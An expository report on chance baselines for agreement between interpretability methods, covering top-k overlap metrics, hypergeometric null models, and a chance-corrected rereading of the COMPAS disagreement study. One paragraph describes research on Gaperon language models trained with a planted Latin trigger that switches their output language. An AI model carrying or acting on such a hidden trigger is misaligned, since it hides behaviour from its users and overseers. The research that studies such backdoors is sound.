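# Null models and chance baselines for agreement between interpretability methods

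## What two interpretability methods share when they are said to agree

Interpretability methods are procedures for finding out what a trained machine-learning model relies on when it produces an output. They rest on different assumptions, and two of them applied to the same model rarely give the same result. Researchers therefore often run several and report how far the results overlap. For example, two methods might share six of their ten most important features. Two procedures that picked features at random would also share some of them, and sometimes most, so the reported overlap is informative only to the extent that it differs from the overlap expected by chance. Researchers use a null model to work out this chance baseline.

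### Scores for inputs, subsets of a network

An attribution method scores each input feature for its influence on a model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, represents the model as a function that turns an input with d features into a single number. The method returns d numbers, one per feature, that divide the credit or blame for that prediction.

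In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained models on data about 4,937 criminal defendants from the well-known COMPAS dataset. The models use seven features (age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, length of stay in jail, degree of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years) to predict whether the COMPAS risk score rates a defendant as high or low risk. For one high-risk defendant, an attribution method might return +0.30 for prior crimes, −0.21 for age, +0.08 for length of stay and values near zero for the other four. A positive score means that the feature pushed the prediction towards "high risk", and a negative score means that it pushed the prediction towards "low risk".

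Attribution methods compute their scores in different ways. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, fits a simple linear model to them and uses its coefficients as scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, and its user has to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, so its scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to such choices, and argue that every attribution method involves them. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both work as intended.

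Circuit discovery, by contrast, searches a network for a circuit, a subset of the network's components, or of the connections (edges) between them, that is said to produce a behaviour. Each component or edge is either in the circuit or not. The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, by replacing the activity of chosen components and observing how the output changed.

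*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. Its algorithm starts from the whole network, works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

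The 26 heads and the 68 edges come from the same network but from different pools. A unit is whatever a method scores or selects (a feature, a token, a pixel, a head, an edge), and the pool is all n units the method could have selected. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 26 heads are 18% of a pool of 144. Wang and colleagues, however, count each head separately at each position in the text, which makes their circuit only 1.1% of the pool. For edges, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives a pool of 32,491. The COMPAS pool has seven units. The size of the pool and the number of units selected from it largely determine how much two results will overlap by chance.

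### From results to lists, and from lists to a figure

Raw scores from two attribution methods have no common scale. A LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things, and nearly all the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought it pointless to compare them directly. So researchers compare orderings instead. They sort the units by score, usually ignoring the sign, and keep either the whole ranking or only the first k units (the top-k set).

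Circuit discovery often includes the same step. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which a method scores every edge on every example, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves a target share of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. Such a circuit is a top-k set whose k depends on the target. The deletion algorithm of Conmy and colleagues instead returns an unranked set.

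Suppose now that two methods have ranked a pool of ten units, A to J.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| Method 2 | C | A | F | B | H | D | E | J | G | I |

Feature agreement is the number of units that two top-k sets share, divided by k. At k = 4 the sets are {A, B, C, D} and {C, A, F, B}. They share three units, so feature agreement is 3/4 = 0.75. At k = 5 the added units are E and H, neither of which is shared, so feature agreement falls to 3/5 = 0.60. Krishna and colleagues also define a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts a shared unit only if it holds the same position in both lists. Rank agreement between the lists above is zero at every k from 1 to 10.

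The Jaccard index divides the number of shared units by the number of units in either set. At k = 4 that is 3/5 = 0.60, lower than the feature agreement although the sets are the same. For two sets of equal size with feature agreement a, the Jaccard index is a/(2 − a). It is easy to misread one measure as the other. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five attribution methods on models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA, and compared the 20 highest-scoring positions in each sequence. The best-matched pair of methods had a mean Jaccard index of 0.494. For two sets of 20, that corresponds to about 13 shared positions, a feature agreement of 0.66, but they take it to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of the positions they rate most important. Unlike feature agreement, the Jaccard index also works for sets of different sizes, which is useful for circuits.

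Rank correlation uses the whole list. For Spearman's rho, take the difference d between each unit's two ranks, square the differences and add them up; with n units and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the example the squares sum to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/990 = 0.73. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of units. The two methods put 35 of the 45 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders, so τ = (35 − 10)/45 = 0.56. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for an identical one, but the values in between are not directly comparable, so the lower tau does not mean that the lists agree less than rho indicates.

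Tau treats a swap at ranks 9 and 10 exactly like a swap at ranks 1 and 2. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) objects to this on the ground that disorder among the top items is more serious when only those will be used, and prefers rank-biased overlap. This measure computes feature agreement at every depth of the two lists and takes a weighted average in which the weights shrink with depth. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the formula as

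RBO = ((1 − p)/p) Σ A_d p^d,

where A_d is the feature agreement at depth d and p, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks. In the example the agreement is 0 at depth 1 (A against C), 0.50 at depth 2, 0.67 at depth 3, and eventually 1 at depth 10. If it stays at 1 from there on, rank-biased overlap is 0.30 for p = 0.5, 0.59 for p = 0.8 and 0.76 for p = 0.9.

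The same pair of lists can score anywhere from 0 to 0.76, depending on the measure and its settings. The choice can also change which methods appear to agree best. In the DNA experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the highest Spearman correlation, 0.373, was between LIME and a method that mutates the sequence one letter at a time. The highest top-20 Jaccard index was for a different pair, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both explain a prediction relative to a reference input.

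### Why researchers compare methods at all

The true importance of each feature to a model is typically unavailable in the settings where people need explanations, as Krishna and colleagues point out, so attribution methods usually can't be scored against it. Agreement between methods then serves as a substitute. A catalogue of evaluation techniques from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists several papers that compute similarity across methods on the assumption that high agreement reflects convergence on a reliable explanation.

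Zhou and colleagues argue that if several methods reliably recovered the true explanation of a prediction, they should give consistent results, so strong inconsistency is a reason to doubt at least some of them. Consistent results are much weaker evidence that the methods are right, because methods can share a flaw. The DFKI catalogue cites a warning from Kumar and colleagues that using one method to validate another may simply propagate their common assumptions.

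*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays attributions from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, together with rules extracted from the same model, so that users can look for agreements and contradictions. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are two ways of computing Shapley values, so a match between them is weak evidence that Shapley values were the right thing to compute. Users also judge the agreement by eye, so there is no score to compare with a chance baseline. A score would not be enough without that comparison. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on explanations for poultry disease detection, criticises existing agreement-based frameworks for quantifying similarity without testing whether the consensus exceeds chance.

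### Three comparisons with the same arithmetic

A Jaccard index of 0.5 can mean different things depending on where the two sets came from. The DNA study compares two methods on one model, so its figures help show how much an explanation depends on the choice of method.

Other researchers compare repeated runs of one method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on 100 datasets that they made by resampling the original examples. Averaged over models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561; when they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.799. These figures measure stability. A stable method can still be wrong, but an unstable one is unlikely to match a different method closely. It is sometimes unclear whether a study compares one method with itself or with another. Mahale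 used one software tool on one model and one task, under 7,561 combinations of settings that an analyst could defend, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04. But the settings included six ways of scoring edges, which many researchers would count as different methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method and changes the model. It applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions, and treats agreement between their explanations as a separate question from which method to trust on a given model.

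The remaining comparison is between a method's output and a reference, a result that the researcher treats as correct. For text, the reference is often the set of words that human annotators marked as the reason for a label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, scores the match by "intersection over union", another name for the Jaccard index. Conmy and colleagues used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and checked how many of the known edges their algorithm recovered and how many others it included. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports agreement between methods alongside agreement with humans, in the same units.

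How informative a match with a reference is depends on the reference. Human annotators mark what would persuade a human, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) says an explanation similar to their choices may be desirable even where it departs from the network's actual reasoning. Some papers use SHAP as the reference because of its theoretical grounding, but this is still a comparison between two methods rather than a check against the truth.

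### What "chance" means

Krishna and colleagues computed feature agreement for their COMPAS heatmaps with k = 5 in a pool of seven features. Two sets of five features drawn at random from seven share 71% of their members on average, since each feature in one set has a five-in-seven chance of being in the other. A feature agreement of 0.71 on this dataset is therefore no better than chance. The toy lists above had a similar score of 0.75, but that is well above chance because they used k = 4 in a pool of ten, where random drawing gives 0.40 on average.

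The blind draw is a null model, a stated random process that produces results that agree only by chance while keeping chosen properties of the data. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* describes the aim as randomising the one aspect of interest and holding everything else constant. The blind draw keeps the pool size and list lengths fixed and randomises which features are on the lists. The average agreement under a null model is the chance level, which is the zero point for chance-corrected scores.

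Choosing what the null model holds constant takes judgement, because the choice changes the chance level. Suppose two methods each select 10 words from a document of 100. If the null model draws from all 100 words, two random sets share one word on average, so the chance level is 0.10. But suppose both methods only ever select from the document's 20 nouns and verbs, whatever the model being interpreted is doing. A null model with the same restriction draws from those 20 words, so two random sets share five on average and the chance level is 0.50. An observed agreement of 0.50 is then no better than chance, although it is five times the chance level under the first null model.

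"Chance" always means chance under a stated null model. The same problem arises when researchers compare clusterings, which are groupings of data produced by algorithms. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) reports that conclusions from chance-corrected similarity can change with the random model used for the correction, and recommends that practitioners justify their choice of model.

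## Calculating the overlap of two random top-k lists

A size-matched null draws both lists at random from the same pool, with every unit equally likely to appear on either list. The overlap expected by chance and the probability of each possible overlap can be calculated exactly, without simulation. These probabilities show how surprising a particular result would be under the null.

### Counting the possible overlaps

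Take a pool of n units from which method 1 has selected k. Method 2 now selects k units at random. It has C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) possible selections, all equally likely. To share exactly x units with method 1, it has to take x of the k units on method 1's list, which it can do in C(k, x) ways. It then has to fill its other k − x places from the n − k units that method 1 left out, which it can do in C(n − k, k − x) ways. The probability that the overlap X equals x is therefore

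P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, k − x) / C(n, k).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The derivation holds method 1's list fixed, so only one of the two lists has to be random. Even if method 1 returns the same k features for every input, its overlap with a second method that picks at random follows this distribution. The formula fails when both methods favour the same features regardless of what the model computes, as in the earlier example of nouns and verbs.

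Each of method 1's k units has a k/n chance of being on method 2's list, so the expected overlap is k × k/n = k²/n. Dividing by k gives an expected feature agreement of k/n, the share of the pool that each list takes up.

Lists that take up more than half the pool can't avoid each other. Together they have 2k places, and the pool has only n units to fill them, so at least 2k − n units must appear on both. The COMPAS comparison from the disagreement study has n = 7 and k = 5, which forces an overlap of at least three. Only three results are possible:

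| Shared features | Selections (of 21) | Probability | Feature agreement | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C(5, 3) · C(2, 2) = 10 | 10/21 = 0.476 | 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.429 |
| 4 | C(5, 4) · C(2, 1) = 10 | 10/21 = 0.476 | 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| 5 | C(5, 5) · C(2, 0) = 1 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.000 |

The mean overlap is 75/21 = 3.57 features, which gives the chance level of 5/7 found earlier. Two random lists share at least four of their five features in 11 cases out of 21, so guesswork would produce a feature agreement of at least 0.80 for a single defendant more often than not. The lists match perfectly in one case out of 21. The lowest possible feature agreement here is 0.60, although that looks like moderate agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

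Lists of different lengths need only a small change. If one set has a units and the other has b, then

P(X = x) = C(a, x) · C(n − a, b − x) / C(n, b),

and the expected overlap is ab/n. The overlap can't be smaller than a + b − n or larger than the shorter list. Feature agreement no longer has a single natural denominator, though, and the choice matters. Suppose that annotators have marked 4 words of a 20-word sentence as the reason for its label, and an attribution method selects 8 words. A random selection of 8 would hit 4 × 8/20 = 1.6 marked words on average. That is 40% of the marked words but only 20% of the selected ones. The share of a reference that a method recovers by chance equals the share of the pool that the method selects, so a method can raise its recovery rate simply by selecting more. The Jaccard index charges for the extra words, but it has a ceiling below 1 when the sizes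 differ. In this example it can't exceed 4/8 = 0.5, even if the method finds every marked word, and its chance level is 0.163.

### The expected Jaccard index and its shortcut

For two lists of length k that share x units, the Jaccard index is x/(2k − x). It is tempting to put the average overlap, k²/n, into this formula, which gives the convenient expression k/(2n − k). For n = 7 and k = 5 that is 5/9 = 0.556. The true average weights each possible index by its probability:

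(10 × 0.429 + 10 × 0.667 + 1 × 1.000)/21 = 0.569.

The shortcut comes out low because the index is convex in the overlap, so each additional shared feature raises it by more than the last. Going from three shared features to four adds 0.238, and going from four to five adds 0.333. Draws with above-average overlap therefore raise the average index by more than draws equally far below average lower it. The shortcut is exact only when the overlap can't vary, as when k = n. Otherwise it is always too low, which makes observed agreement look slightly further above chance than it is.

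| Pool n | List length k | Forced minimum overlap | Mean overlap k²/n | Feature agreement k/n | Expected Jaccard, exact | Shortcut k/(2n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3.57 | 0.714 | 0.569 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.400 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.250 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.333 |
| 44 | 11 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.250 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
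| 100 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| 512 | 20 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.039 | 0.0204 | 0.0199 |

Lists of 5 from 20 and of 11 from 44 both cover a quarter of the pool, so they have the same expected feature agreement and the same shortcut value, but the error is smaller for the larger pool. For lists of ten or more that cover a small part of the pool, the error is about 1/(4n), too small to matter in most published figures. The error is larger for very short lists. At k = 1, the index is 1 if the two top units match and 0 if they don't, so the true average is 1/n. The shortcut gives 1/(2n − 1), roughly half of that.

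The last row of the table is a case from genomics. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied attributions for models that take windows of 512 DNA letters as input, and give 0.020 as the chance Jaccard index for two top-20 sets. They object that people sometimes treat an agreement score of 0.5 as a natural midpoint between agreement and disagreement. The 0.494 that Zhou and colleagues found for their best-matched pair of methods would be about 24 times the chance level in a window of that length, but below the chance level on COMPAS with k = 5.

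### From an average to a tail probability

The chance level alone doesn't show whether a result a little above it is remarkable. For that, add up the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger one. Suppose two methods share six of their ten most important features. If the pool has 20 features, there are C(20, 10) = 184,756 equally likely selections, and the probability of sharing six or more is

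(44,100 + 14,400 + 2,025 + 100 + 1)/184,756 = 60,626/184,756 = 0.33.

If two methods each pick their top 10 features from a pool of 20 and share 6 of them, their overlap score is 0.60. Two random lists would share at least 6 features about a third of the time. If the pool has 100 features, the score is still 0.60, but the probability of sharing at least 6 by chance is 0.00003, or about one in 31,000.

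In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used this test on attention heads in Gaperon, a family of language models. Gaperon's training data contained a planted trigger, a three-word Latin sequence that makes the model switch from English to French or German. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one carried the effect of the trigger, ranked them again by how strongly each one carried the language of ordinary text, and compared the top ten heads in the two rankings. The Jaccard indices ran from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to between three and six shared heads. Under the size-matched null, the expected index was below 0.01, and the probability of five or more shared heads was below one in a million. Even three shared heads would be unusual, since two random sets of ten from a pool of 512 heads share three or more with a probability of about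 0.0006.

Their appendix gives the hypergeometric formulas. The denominator of the basic probability formula contains a misprint, but the formulas for the expected index and the tail probability are correct. To convert an index J back to an overlap, they compute 2kJ/(1 + J) and round down, which works when J is exact. Rounding to the nearest whole number is safer with published figures, because these are usually rounded already. For example, if two lists of ten heads share five, J is 5/15, which a paper will print as 0.33. That converts back to 4.96, which rounds down to four heads instead of five.

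A small tail probability is evidence only against random selection. Lasnier and colleagues justify a uniform draw by citing evidence that head specialisation is nearly uniform. If some heads scored highly in almost any comparison, two rankings could share them even if the trigger had no special link to language, and a uniform baseline would not account for this.

The tail probability also applies to a single pair of lists, whereas many studies report an average over hundreds of inputs. An average is better compared with the chance level. On COMPAS, the feature agreement of two random lists has a standard deviation of 0.117 for one defendant. If the lists were independent across 1,000 defendants, the average agreement would have a standard deviation of only about 0.004. An average of 0.74 would then be very unlikely under random selection, but only 0.026 above the chance level. With many inputs,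 even a small excess can be statistically significant, so the size of the excess is usually more useful to know.

### What the disagreement study measured

Krishna and colleagues first posted their study in 2022 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. It is worth rereading because they cover several kinds of data, use six metrics, and draw conclusions by comparing scores whose chance levels differ.

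The study began with half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and financial services. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When asked what would count as disagreement, 21 participants said the set of top features was the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The direction of a feature's influence mattered to 19, the order of the top features to 18, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision, to 16.

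The metrics are based on these answers. Feature agreement, rank agreement and Spearman's rank correlation appeared earlier. Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear on both lists with the same sign, meaning that the feature pushed the prediction in the same direction according to both methods. Signed rank agreement also requires the feature to have the same position on both lists. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau.

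Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on the model's gradient (the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input). For tabular data they used COMPAS and German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, and trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models on each. For text they trained a network to sort news sentences by topic, and for images they used an existing classifier. They ran the sampling-based methods on tabular and text data with enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement there.

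They also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked how much the explanations agreed. Participants answered "mostly disagree" in 50% of cases and "completely disagree" in 18%. According to the appendix, the researchers chose the defendant for each pair of methods whose two rankings correlated most strongly, so the examples favoured agreement. Participants saw signed scores for all seven features, so the two explanations always contained the same features and could differ only in their scores. These judgements have no obvious chance level, but they suggest that people notice differences in order and direction that feature agreement ignores.

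### Chance levels for the six metrics

The paper compares its scores with one another and with perfect agreement. The chance levels below were calculated for this report from the definitions, not taken from the paper. The null model assumes that each method orders the features at random and gives each one a positive or negative sign with equal probability, independently of the other method.

For rank agreement, method 2 is equally likely to put any of the n features at a given position, so it matches method 1 there with probability 1/n. The metric averages over k positions, so its expected value is also 1/n, whatever k is. Random signs match half the time, so the signed versions of feature agreement and rank agreement have half the chance levels of the unsigned versions. On average, two random orderings agree on the order of half of all pairs and have a rank correlation of zero.

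| Metric | Chance level | COMPAS (n = 7, k = 5) | German Credit (n = 20, k = 10) | News sentences (n = 44, k = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | k/n | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | k/(2n) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 1/n | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/(2n) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

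The news column uses the average sentence length, because the study set k = 11 as a quarter of that average. Sentences vary in length, so the true chance levels are slightly higher than those in the column.

The assumption about signs is the weakest part of the null model. If both methods give positive scores to 80% of features, two independent signs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the chance level of sign agreement on COMPAS rises from 0.36 to 0.49. An analyst with access to the raw scores should use the observed proportions of positive and negative signs instead.

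*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, can be used to check the formulas. It scores explanations of logistic regression models against the models' own coefficients, using the same six metrics, and includes a baseline that assigns importance at random. On the Adult Income dataset, which has 13 features, the random baseline had a rank agreement of 0.073, where 1/n is 0.077, and a signed rank agreement of 0.034, where 1/(2n) is 0.038. Pairwise rank agreement was 0.501 and rank correlation was 0.003, close to the expected 0.5 and 0. The benchmark aggregates feature agreement and sign agreement over a range of k, so they can't be compared with a single k/n, but sign agreement (0.093) was about half of feature agreement (0.188), as expected.

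The random row also changes how some of the other rows read. On the same dataset SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.363 with the coefficients, about twice the random baseline, but a rank agreement of only 0.041, lower than the baseline's 0.073. It tended to find features with large coefficients and then put them in the wrong positions. Without the random row, 0.041 would look like a small amount of agreement. (SHAP takes account of a feature's value as well as its coefficient, so this is not proof that SHAP is wrong about the model.)

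For another dataset, n in the table must be the number of features the methods score, which can be larger than the number in the original data. A categorical feature such as occupation often becomes several columns, one per category, before it reaches the model. *OpenXAI* notes that one of its datasets expands to 60 features in this way. If the methods score the columns separately, the chance level of rank agreement for that dataset is 1/60.

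### Rereading the results

Krishna and colleagues use a heatmap for each metric to compare pairs of methods on the neural network trained on COMPAS. They report slightly higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other four metrics, and they interpret the lower values as more disagreement. But these two metrics also have the highest chance levels, 0.71 and 0.50, so random explanations would produce the same broad pattern. On this dataset, a feature agreement of 0.70 is slightly worse than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.30 is about twice the chance level, so a higher value can be weaker evidence of agreement.

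Comparisons within one heatmap are more reliable because every cell has the same n and k, and therefore the same chance level under this null model. The study found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, while pairs that crossed these two groups disagreed. Chance overlap between uniformly random lists can't explain that contrast, although similarities between the methods' formulas might. Different chance levels also can't explain the finding that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network compared with logistic regression, because the two models had the same features.

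The conclusion about the number of features is less secure. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower on German Credit than on COMPAS when the researchers compared the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of features. They suggest that consistent explanations are less likely with 20 features than with seven because there are more possible rankings and signs. More possible rankings do lower the rank agreement expected by chance, which is 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.05 on German Credit, but this can reduce the score even when the methods are equally consistent. If two methods put the same feature in a given position for good reasons 30% of the time, and otherwise match at the chance rate, their rank agreement would be 0.30 + 0.70/7 = 0.40 on COMPAS and 0.30 + 0.70/20 = 0.335 on German Credit.

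The paper's appendix gives a fairer comparison because it uses two metrics whose chance level doesn't depend on n. It reports rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement for neural networks on four tabular datasets with seven to 128 features. Krishna and colleagues saw no drastic change in disagreement as the number of features grew, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset. So the lower rank agreement on German Credit is probably due in part, and perhaps in large part, to its lower chance level. Measuring how much of the difference remains would require chance-corrected scores.

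The same caution applies to the study's comparison of text with tabular data. It found more disagreement on news sentences and suggested that disagreement may worsen as the number of features increases. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were under 0.1 in most cases, which the paper describes as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. With 44 words, however, chance rank agreement is only 0.023, so a value under 0.1 could be 0.09, about four times chance, or 0.02, no better than random. Feature agreement is easier to interpret. It was 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input, against a chance level of 0.25. Two random COMPAS lists get a higher raw score, but 0.61 is much better evidence of agreement because it is well above chance for this dataset.

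On COMPAS, rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k increased. Chance doesn't explain the decline, because the chance levels of these metrics stay at 1/7 and 1/14 for every k. Rank agreement at depth k is the average rate of exact matches over positions 1 to k, so it can fall only if later positions match less often than earlier ones. The methods therefore agreed better about which features came first than about the order further down, which is fairly reassuring for people who look only at the top few features. This pattern is harder to see in feature agreement, because its chance level rises with k and reaches 1 when the list includes every feature.

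Krishna and colleagues also tried softer metrics and concluded that these show slightly less disagreement. One of them, weighted rank agreement, gives a shared feature credit of 1 − d/k when its positions in the two lists are d places apart. It gave higher scores than rank agreement on COMPAS, but it would also do so for random lists. Any position in one random list has probability 1/n of holding the same feature as any given position in the other. Summing the expected credit over all k² pairs of positions and dividing by k gives a chance level of (2k² + 1)/(3kn). For n = 7 and k = 5 that is 0.49, compared with 0.14 for ordinary rank agreement. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the higher chance level.

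Another variant, top-k pairwise rank agreement, shifts the chance level in the opposite direction. It covers only features that appear on at least one of the two lists. If one feature is only on method 1's list and another is only on method 2's, the methods necessarily rank them in opposite orders, so the pair counts as a disagreement. Random orderings therefore score below 0.50. They score 0.44 for n = 7 and k = 5, and less than 0.25 when short lists from a large pool have no features in common. A reader who assumed a chance level of 0.50 would mistake random orderings for methods that disagree more than chance predicts.

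On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. The chance levels for both metrics depend on the number of regions. With four regions and k = 3, for example, they would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the rank agreement would be further above chance than the feature agreement. Rank correlation has a chance level of 0 for any number of units, so it is easier to compare between regions and pixels. It was 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP, far above chance. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, so they ordered the pixels no more alike than two random orderings would.

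## Choosing k and correcting the score for chance

Two random top-k lists from the same n units share a fraction k/n of their entries on average, so the choice of k partly determines the score. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise with k, even between unrelated methods, and always reaches 1 at k = n.

A fixed k causes a related problem when inputs differ in length. Suppose a study compares the four highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) in every text. The last column of the table gives the raw score for two methods whose agreement is always 30% of the way from chance to perfect.

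| Tokens in the text | Chance feature agreement | Expected Jaccard | Raw score, 30% of the way from chance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The methods are equally consistent in every row, but their raw score is more than twice as high on the shortest text as on the longest. Methods will therefore appear to agree on a dataset of short texts. In the disagreement study by Krishna and colleagues, k was 11 for news sentences, so any sentence of 11 words or fewer would automatically have scored a perfect 1.

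### Fixed and dynamic k for text explanations

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* was an early attempt to deal with this "sentence length bias". Jonathan Kamp, Lisa Beinborn and Antske Fokkens trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran six attribution methods on the test examples, which averaged 21 tokens but ranged from 5 to 113. Human annotators had marked about four words per example as the reason for the label.

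Their measure, agreement@k, takes every token that at least one method selected and averages the share of methods that selected it. With two methods, a shared token counts 1 and an unshared one counts ½, so the result is (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.5, and a score of 0.61 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.22.

At fixed k, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially on short lists. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input agreed least, and their scores rose with k. The researchers then set k separately for each method and text by selecting every token that scored higher than both its neighbours and above the text's average. This dynamic rule mainly helped the two methods with the lowest agreement. For gradient times input, agreement was 0.10 higher than at k = 1, 0.02 higher than at k = 4 and 0.01 higher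 than at k = 5, with no gain over larger k.

Longer lists alone would also produce that pattern. The dynamic rule selected 7.3 tokens on average for Integrated Gradients, compared with 4.5 for SHAP. In a text of 21 tokens, expected agreement@k rises from 0.56 for random lists of four to 0.60 for random lists of seven, and this increase is larger than the rule's gain over k = 4.

The same researchers, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, checked this a year later in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024). They first shuffled pairs of lists that each covered 16% of the pool, the share that four tokens take up in an average text. This gave a baseline of 0.54, against an observed average of 0.61. But the 0.61 came from dynamic lists, which are longer than four tokens, so the baseline was too low. For a better-matched baseline, they shuffled each method's scores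 within each text, applied the dynamic rule to the shuffled scores, and measured agreement with the original. These baselines ranged from 0.56 to 0.60 and averaged 0.58, which cuts the excess over chance from 0.07 to about 0.03.

The methods also differ widely, which the average does not show. LIME and SHAP had an agreement of 0.78 with each other, against baselines of 0.57 and 0.56. Integrated Gradients had a baseline of 0.60, and its agreement with other methods never exceeded 0.59. Its lists are also about as long as random scores would produce. In a sequence of independent random scores, spread symmetrically around their average, about 29% of positions are above-average peaks. That gives seven peaks in a text of 24 tokens, the average length in this study, and the dynamic rule found 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

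Kamp and colleagues then changed the rule so that a peak had to exceed the average of only the positive scores. This shortened the lists for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to about 3.5 tokens. They report that all methods now passed the baseline test, though the best agreement for these two was only 0.03 above the baseline.

A dynamic k reduces length bias. Longer texts have more peaks, so the share of the text a method selects, and therefore the chance level, changes less with length than under a fixed k. But the chance level is still above zero, and it now differs between methods.

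### Two choices of k from autumn 2026

Lists of a fixed length are still common. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five attribution methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each method and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of methods. They chose this index partly because it is "threshold-free once the Top-k sets are defined".

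This is true in that the index needs no second cut-off, but its value still depends on the first. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected Jaccard index of two random lists is 0.014 at k = 5, 0.054 at k = 20 and 0.33 at k = 100. The researchers looked at k = 5, 10, 50 and 100 in a preliminary inspection but don't report scores for those values. They found that short lists made the index vary more between pairs, and that long lists filled up with function words without changing the comparative pattern much.

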